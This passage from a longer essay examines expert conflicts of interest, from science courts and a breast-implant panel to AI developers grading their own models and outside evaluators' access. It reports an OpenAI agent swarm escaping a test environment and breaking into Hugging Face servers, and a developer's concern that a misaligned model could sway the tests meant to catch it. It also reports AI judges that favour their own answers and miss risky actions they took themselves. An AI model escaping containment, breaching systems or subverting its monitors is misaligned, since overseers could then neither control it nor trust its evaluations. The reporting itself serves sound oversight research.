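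This is a surprising conclusion from someone who helped design the court, but it rests on a few trials in which little depended on the result. An advocate with more at stake could keep a claim on the disputed list by refusing to concede it. The tobacco industry wanted the public to see a controversy about passive smoking, and a published list of disagreements would have provided one. A lay reader of the list also faces Goldman's problem of two experts who contradict each other, and needs someone to tell her whether both views are reasonable.

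In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "fact forums", which kept the judges but gave them less to do. Advocates would argue, cross-examine each other and negotiate under a referee until they had found as many statements as possible that both sides could accept. A technical panel would then write opinions on the points still in dispute, saying what seemed to be known and what was still uncertain. Drexler compared the result to a set of journal articles followed by a short review, with no policy recommendations. A university could hold such a forum without a new law, although the side that was winning could still refuse to take part.

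### Why two paid advocates may find more than one neutral investigator

The proposals so far assume that advocates already have evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* who will look for it, and argued that two advocates, each paid to support one side, can uncover more than a single neutral investigator.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. A regulator has to decide whether to change the legal limit on a pesticide. One investigation might find evidence of harm, which would justify a stricter limit, and another might find evidence of benefits, which would justify a looser one. Each costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of finding something. The limit stays the same if both fail, or if both succeed, because the evidence cancels out. The regulator can't see how hard anyone has looked, so she can base payment only on the final decision.

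The table shows what happens if she hires one investigator.

| What the investigator does | Limit changes | Limit stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| One investigation | 50% | 50% |
| Both investigations | 50% | 50% |

If the regulator pays for a change, the investigator will carry out one investigation and stop, because the second costs another $1,000 and is as likely to cancel her first result as to produce a new one. If the regulator pays for leaving the limit alone, the investigator will do nothing. Paying different amounts for a stricter and a looser limit doesn't help either, because doing only one of the two investigations will always be more profitable than doing both.

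Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and promises each slightly more than $4,000 if the decision favors his side. An advocate wins if he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 25% of the time. His expected payment is therefore just over $1,000, enough to cover the cost of looking. He can't win without looking, so both advocates investigate, and the regulator pays on average little more than the investigations cost.

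The argument is about effort, so it matters less when someone can check the work or when the investigator is conscientious enough to look at both sides anyway. It also depends on a decision maker who can promise rewards in advance. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied experts who have their own interest in the outcome and receive no such promise. Such experts may search less when another expert is also searching, and the decision maker may be better off with one biased expert than with two.

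The advantage also disappears if one side can't afford to investigate. If the pesticide's makers pay for their investigation but nearby residents can't pay for theirs, the limit is loosened 50% of the time instead of 25%. In half of those cases, the residents could have found evidence of harm that would have kept the limit in place. Accounting firms had the same kind of advantage over investors in the fight over audit rules.

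A judge who hears only two sides also depends on them to expose each other's omissions. Cross-examination is supposed to do this, but *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* repeats a remark that there is little empirical evidence on how it works. Advocates also tend to become convinced of their own side, as Spamann's law students did within an hour. This bias does less damage here than elsewhere because the advocates don't decide the verdict.

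### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, which they blamed for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Each side hired experts, who disagreed. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge in Alabama managing about 27,000 of the cases, appointed four scientists to review the evidence for the courts. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, followed the process for the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts.

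A six-person selection panel spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. They wanted active researchers who understood the science but had not taken a position on implants, so they ruled out anyone who had studied the implants' effects. They also ruled out people with significant ties to the companies being sued or close ties to possible plaintiffs. They spent more than 100 hours searching databases for publications, court appearances and financial interests. The panel members also sold their own shares in the companies.

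Candidates also had to sign a form stating that they had no conflict of interest, which revealed conflicts that long telephone conversations had missed. One candidate said he had no conflicts, then declined to sign because he had testified for one of the companies six months earlier for a five-figure fee. Toxicologists were especially hard to find because so many had worked for the manufacturers. All four scientists who eventually served had turned the job down at least once.

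The panel's immunologist, epidemiologist, toxicologist and rheumatologist each wrote one chapter of the report. They reported in November 1998 that existing research did not show that the implants caused these diseases. The epidemiologist found no association between the implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The immunologist found that many of the studies were badly designed, and concluded that they did not show that silicone disturbed the immune system.

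Lawyers for both sides then cross-examined the panel over eight days. This reversed Kantrowitz's arrangement, since the advocates were now questioning the judges. Some of the scientists resented being cross-examined, and one thought the report should be judged only on its scientific merit.

### The conflict alleged against one member

The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that the rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell of the University of Ottawa, had dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a former maker of implants. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe* reports that Tugwell had accepted $750 to attend a three-hour meeting on other matters and had asked Bristol-Myers Squibb and 3M, another defendant, for $5,500 in donations to support conferences. It also reports that a close colleague had accepted at least $200,000 for work for a Bristol-Myers Squibb subsidiary.

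The screening had gaps. Tugwell had disclosed a donation of $5,000 but not one of $500. The form required members to notify the selection panel of any later changes, but by then the panel had dissolved. Nobody had screened the colleague, a statistician who helped with Tugwell's part of the work.

The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the panel and withdraw its report. He refused in April 1999, finding that Tugwell's work was unbiased and that Tugwell had reasonably believed such contacts were allowed. Pointer also thought that excluding everyone with industry funding would rule out many of the best-qualified academics. But he accepted that there was at least an arguable appearance of bias, and let the plaintiffs' lawyers question Tugwell about it at length.

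Even if Tugwell was unbiased, he could still have had a conflict of interest. The $750 created only a minor conflict by Thompson's test of severity, but the colleague's $200,000 is harder to dismiss.

There are better reasons to trust the panel's conclusion than Pointer's opinion of Tugwell. The other three members reached similar conclusions in their own fields, and Hooper and colleagues report that later independent panels agreed. But the panel had only one rheumatologist, so no other member could have caught a slanted reading of the rheumatology evidence. One member later wished the court had appointed two people from each field.

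The process took three years and cost nearly $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the panel. A federal judge in Oregon, Robert Jones, had appointed four scientists to advise him on about 70 similar cases. They finished in four months for about $76,000, partly because they advised only one judge and did not have to testify at trials across the country. Jones's search was also less formal. He asked his first cousin, a professor of biochemistry, to find the scientists.

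### Whether facts can be separated from values

The classic objection to Kantrowitz's first rule is that scientists make value judgements in reaching factual findings. The philosopher Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want more evidence before declaring a drug free of poison than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects.

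Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government dismissed the science court in 1993 on the related ground that defining the problem is often subjective and political. Kantrowitz replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He cited David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be done follows from the facts alone. But that argument doesn't show that a scientist can state the facts without making value judgements.

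Mazur's reply is more practical. He accepts that values influence all research to some degree, but says the trouble comes from people whose factual claims change with the policy they favour. In his trials, one could always ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made nearby residents ill without asking what the government should do for them.

The implant panel is evidence for both sides of this dispute. Its members answered a factual question without recommending who should win. But Pointer had asked whether research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause disease. If the research is poor, the answer is no, even if the implants are harmful. This suits a lawsuit, where the plaintiff has to prove her case. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new implant might instead ask whether research gives a reliable basis for calling it safe, and with the same poor studies the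 answer would again be no.

Judges can reduce the problem by saying how confident they are and leaving others to decide whether that confidence is enough. Pointer did something similar when he asked the panel whether reasonable scientists might disagree with it. But someone still has to choose the question, and an interested party should not do that alone.

### Whether disinterested judges know enough

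The other main objection is that people without a stake may not understand the subject well enough to judge it. The selection panel for the implant cases deliberately passed over the scientists who knew most about implants. One of the four people it chose knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the studies of implants. She had time to read them, but a judge with less time or a less relevant background might have missed a great deal.

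At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, committees of scientists score grant applications. The reviewers who understand a proposal best often work on the same topic, and they may favour it because they think their own field is important.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li measured both effects. She judged the quality of proposals by the publications and citations that followed, and looked at whether committee members worked in the applicant's area. To isolate bias, she compared applicants whose work was equally close to the committee's but who had different numbers of permanent members among their related reviewers. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. If only knowledge mattered, that influence should not have helped an applicant whose proposal was no better.

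Li found that NIH reviewers were biased in favour of their own areas but were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in those areas. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, and Li warns that choosing more impartial reviewers could lower the quality of the research the NIH funds.

Familiarity doesn't always make reviewers kinder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers whose expertise was closer to the applicant's gave harsher scores. An expert may see flaws that others miss, or may be hard on a rival. Li also points out a harm that her comparison leaves out. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, she says that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and applications.

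Li's result is good evidence against excluding everyone who works near a topic, but much weaker evidence for tolerating a financial stake, because most of her reviewers gained nothing directly from a colleague's grant. An assessor who depends on a client for income may be just as well informed and far more biased. Li's reviewers both supplied the knowledge and cast the votes, whereas Kantrowitz would have let them argue for a proposal and given the votes to scientists from a neighbouring field. His arrangement might keep most of the knowledge and remove some of the bias, provided those scientists could follow the argument.

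## Safety claims that AI companies make or fund

Li's reviewers were at least scoring other people's proposals, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own systems. A developer sets the thresholds that define a dangerous system, runs most of the tests, and interprets the results in a system card, the report it publishes with the model. It then decides whether to release the model, and it can change the thresholds afterwards. Coke objected that the College of Physicians' censors were judges, ministers and parties at once. An AI developer has all three roles and is also the legislator, because the laws on advanced AI mostly let the company set the thresholds.

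### One model, from threshold to release

Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. One danger the company had to assess was that AI might take over AI research, so that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for catastrophic risks, a model would cross the threshold for this danger if it could fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

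Anthropic ran automated tests, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that the results could no longer show it was below the threshold. The company also disclosed in the system card that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software and analyse the results. It acknowledged the risk that a model with aims its makers didn't intend could influence the tests meant to catch it.

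The verdict therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. By Anthropic's account, five of them at first gave answers suggesting that the model could do a junior researcher's job, or soon could with better tools. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model would qualify within three months.

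All five may have misunderstood the question, but so may some of the other eleven, and Anthropic described no such conversation with them. Checking only the unwelcome answers is a form of biased assimilation. When Anthropic surveyed staff about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it left the answers as they were and said that follow-up conversations would probably have lowered the numbers again.

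Anthropic made a similar case in its first Risk Report, also from February. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but still called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic was probably right, but readers had little way to know that from its argument.

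### Rewriting the policy

On 24 February, nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy it had used to judge the model. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new version if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In return, it promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of its safety plans.

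Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. He may be right, since a pause by the most careful company could leave development to less careful ones. But this position also lets Anthropic keep building and selling models, and the company didn't have to convince anyone outside it before adopting the position.

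A company that fixes its threshold early commits itself to a standard before it knows which answer will be profitable, like the adviser who sees the ball before learning about the commission. If the company can revise the threshold once a model comes close, it can choose a standard after learning which answer is profitable. Drug companies have much less freedom to make such changes, because the FDA holds them to the methods they specified before the trial.

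Revisions can also improve a policy. METR had complained that Anthropic's argument neglected acceleration short of full automation, and version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, has a threshold for such acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless expects AI companies to change thresholds when their models cross them in ways that seem harmless.

### Two estimates of Anthropic's speed

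*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July threshold. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' capabilities improve, compared with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

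In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. The two findings are compatible, because METR's was about the overall pace of improvement and Anthropic's was only about the speed-up attributable to AI.

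| | Anthropic, September 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has AI caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress? | How fast are Anthropic's models improving, whatever the cause? |
| Compared with | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Answer | Not yet | About twice as fast, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

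METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests of well-specified tasks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's view that a majority of the current acceleration is probably due to AI. METR's guess was about 80%.

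A rough calculation shows how both statements could be true. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. This assumes that the causes add up, which they may not, and the 80% is very uncertain. But someone who accepted all of METR's central figures could still say that AI had not yet doubled the pace by itself.

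The result also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, so the same data should give a lower multiple.

The two organisations also looked at different models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. The estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

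METR's estimate is less certain than a confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team also disagreed among themselves.

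In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number, estimating that the company's latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company's by the same amount. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, thinks the figures may be consistent. Computing power has not grown any faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up, and she estimates that researchers would have to find them two to three times as fast. Because finding them also takes computing power for experiments, a simple economic model implies that researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out. That is close to the employees' estimate, but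 slightly different assumptions would give a very different number.

### Where the two organisations did disagree

METR disagreed more directly with Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the wording of the private version that Anthropic gave METR as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

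Anthropic's category "Not yet by a factor of 2" covers an acceleration of 1.2 times as well as one of 1.97 times. It resembles the vague messages in Crawford and Sobel's theory, and choosing it kept Anthropic below its own threshold. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

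METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR published in November. That week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document, which may explain why Anthropic's language there was more cautious than in August.

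It isn't clear which answer would have served Anthropic better. A speed-up below twofold spares the company any consequences of crossing the threshold and is easier to reconcile with its chief executive's call in September for the industry to slow down. But the company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens by stating that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of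 forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October review of its claims about misaligned models, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions.

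Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

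His argument about a road map is reasonable, and METR seems to have taken the confidentiality seriously. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't see the material they would need to tell the difference. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's judgement alone, because people who can't inspect the evidence can at least ask whether the person who did had less to gain from the answer than the company.

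### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Companies also pay other people to produce evidence about their models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. It kept the problems private so that AI developers couldn't train their models on the answers. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

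On the same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use them for training.

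Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute had been wrong not to be more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the others. It later built a harder tier of problems, also commissioned by OpenAI, and again held part of it back.

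In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had used an older set of problems and might have used more computing power or better supporting software. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers. But the mathematicians had lent their skill and reputation to a test without knowing who owned it, and for several weeks readers judged o3's score without knowing either. The hold-out set was a better remedy than the promise of openness, because it lets Epoch detect a false score, while openness only warns people that a score could be false.

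### Company money in AI research

The best-known count of academics with company funding is now old. It comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at four leading North American universities, and could establish the funding of 83. Of these, 48 (58%) had received grants or fellowships from large technology companies. The share was also 58% among a smaller group who worked on the ethics of AI, and it rose to 97% when internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments were included.

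Counting researchers who have had financial ties to industry at any point in their careers gives high figures, since one student fellowship is enough to be counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) counts papers instead. Among about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. These papers were cited more often than others, and increasingly cited one another. The data end in 2022, before most of the recent boom. They also rely on authors to declare their funding and don't cover researchers whom companies employ directly.

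None of these figures show that company money changes findings about safety. Two studies come closer by comparing what companies and outsiders choose to examine. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared 186 reports released by developers alongside their models with 183 later evaluations. It found that developers' reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, and that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously.

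One might expect this pattern from the food industry's research on exercise, but it also has innocent explanations. Only a developer can work on a model before its release, and academics may study harms that arise in use because those are the only ones they can see.

No published study appears to have measured sponsorship bias in AI safety research by comparing the conclusions of company-linked and independent studies on the same question. Medicine has thousands of similar trials to compare, but AI safety researchers rarely repeat one another's tests on a model before a newer one replaces it. Company employees also write much of the literature, so it would be hard to find enough independent studies. The medical evidence is a good reason to suspect sponsorship bias in AI safety research, but it can't be used to estimate how large that bias is.

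There is some direct evidence of selective reporting of AI test results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined a popular website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between anonymous answers. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest scorer would probably have landed about two standard errors above its true level. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a result in the same way as choosing the most favorable of many assessors. The website's operators disputed parts of the study, and several of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta.

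### When a model grades its own work

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model has no financial stake in the result, but it may still favour its own answers. This bias is hard to establish, because the model's own answers may in fact be better.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the scores that nine AI judges gave with human experts' ratings of the same answers. Some judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family. A company that uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's may therefore get a biased result, even if nobody intended it.

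*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested how models judge their own answers, using questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were correct. When a strong model was wrong, it still tended to prefer its own answer. Making the models reason at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

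The bias may also affect safety monitoring. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether actions in coding and similar tasks were risky. The models missed more risky actions when they had just taken them in the same conversation than when they saw them in a new one. Merely telling a model that an action was its own did not have this effect. Starting a new conversation for the judgement is an easy precaution, but it does not remove any preference the model has for its own style.

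In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its research led by its own models had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and noted that its models had made the ratings. A constant tendency to exaggerate the models' role can't easily explain the rise, because it should have inflated the February figure too. A bias towards newer models might explain part of it, as might a tendency to give a model credit for work that a person had quietly steered. To check the ratings, people with no connection to Anthropic, or a competitor's model, could rate a sample of the same work.

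### The companies' case

AI companies have good reason to assess their own systems because they know them best. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still depended on two of its researchers, whom it considered the company's best informed on this question. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. An outsider with less time and access would probably have made worse mistakes. Developers can also test a model months before release, when it is still easy to change.

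AI companies also publish findings against their own interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that in June Anthropic warned that its path of development could eventually leave people unable to control AI systems, and argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also revealed that one of its safety classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and the report improved his opinion of the company.

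Anthropic's admission of a gap in the classifier deserves the weight usually given to admissions against interest, because it embarrassed the company and hardly any customer would pay more for a model because of it. The warning about AI that builds itself is harder to judge, since it also promotes the product to investors and customers as extraordinarily powerful. The admission is good evidence that the classifier failed and some evidence that the company doesn't hide every failure, but Anthropic's verdict that the remaining risks were "low" still has to be supported by the tests.

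## Who pays, admits and edits the outside evaluators of AI systems

Someone outside Anthropic could check whether its tests support that verdict. But few organisations have the skill, and none can examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in. These are the main ones:

- METR, the nonprofit that examined the pace of Anthropic's research.
- Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is covertly working against the people who built it.
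- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for overseeing them.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs, a field called interpretability.
- Faculty, an AI firm that belongs to the consultancy Accenture.
- The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, which are parts of their governments.

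All of them depend on AI companies in some way, including those that charge nothing.

### Fees and free computing

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies meter the use of a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided these, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If METR fell out with one of these companies, it could lose resources for its other work as well as the chance to do the next assessment. By Thompson's test, the severity of this conflict depends on how much the tokens are worth compared with METR's budget, which outsiders can't easily find out.

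Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms for a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce is in a much better position than Gujarat's auditors were, but taking no payment removes only one reason to please a company, since the agents in the E-Settle experiment tended to favour their clients even when paid a flat fee.

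Some evaluators take money from the companies they assess. OpenAI has supported outside testing since it launched GPT-4. According to Stan Ventures' summary of its rules, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. This prevents the most blatant bribery, but it would not have removed the BBA's wish for repeat business.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture comes closest to a client-pays model. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is also its commercial partner, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Accenture is so large that one client's fees can hardly matter to the whole firm, but they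 may matter a good deal to the people who handle that client, as they did to audit partners at the big accounting firms.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might pay billions for it, though its refusal to sell suggests that its owners value their independence. A list of fees would not reveal this incentive.

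Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, and some of that money reaches private evaluators. Apollo Research, which also does work for AI companies, developed tests for deception under a contract with the British institute. Public funding ends the dependence on a client's fee, but it doesn't give evaluators access to a company's systems, and a government may have its own reasons to want its AI industry to prosper.

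### Who gets in, and for how long

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and labels them "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Those without company involvement covered Chinese developers' DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. The evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships. An outsider can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model or read training records.

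The developer also decides how much time an evaluator gets. In April 2025 METR was worried about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. SecureBio later had four business days with OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, although evaluators often need at least twenty, according to the standard SecureBio follows. Finding nothing wrong in four days is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in twenty, but the company can truthfully announce in either case that outsiders tested its model.

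An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much a few extra days can matter. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days there but stayed six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

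OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back. But it was free to hold them to the original plan, which would have left them with worse evidence. Even with six days, they had too much material to read. Mother Jones quotes them acknowledging that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with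 employee-level access.

### Two versions of embedding

METR has the widest access of this kind. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reports. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's staff can otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on misalignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

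OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but Transluce pointed out that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is awkward for OpenAI to screen for conflicts of interest, since it is the party most likely to give an evaluator one.

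Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke models to do this, whether models do it when OpenAI's staff use them, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. The team's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

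OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Without that help, evaluators may not know which documents to request.

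OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The first point is fair, but Anthropic had no such standards either and still gave METR more access.

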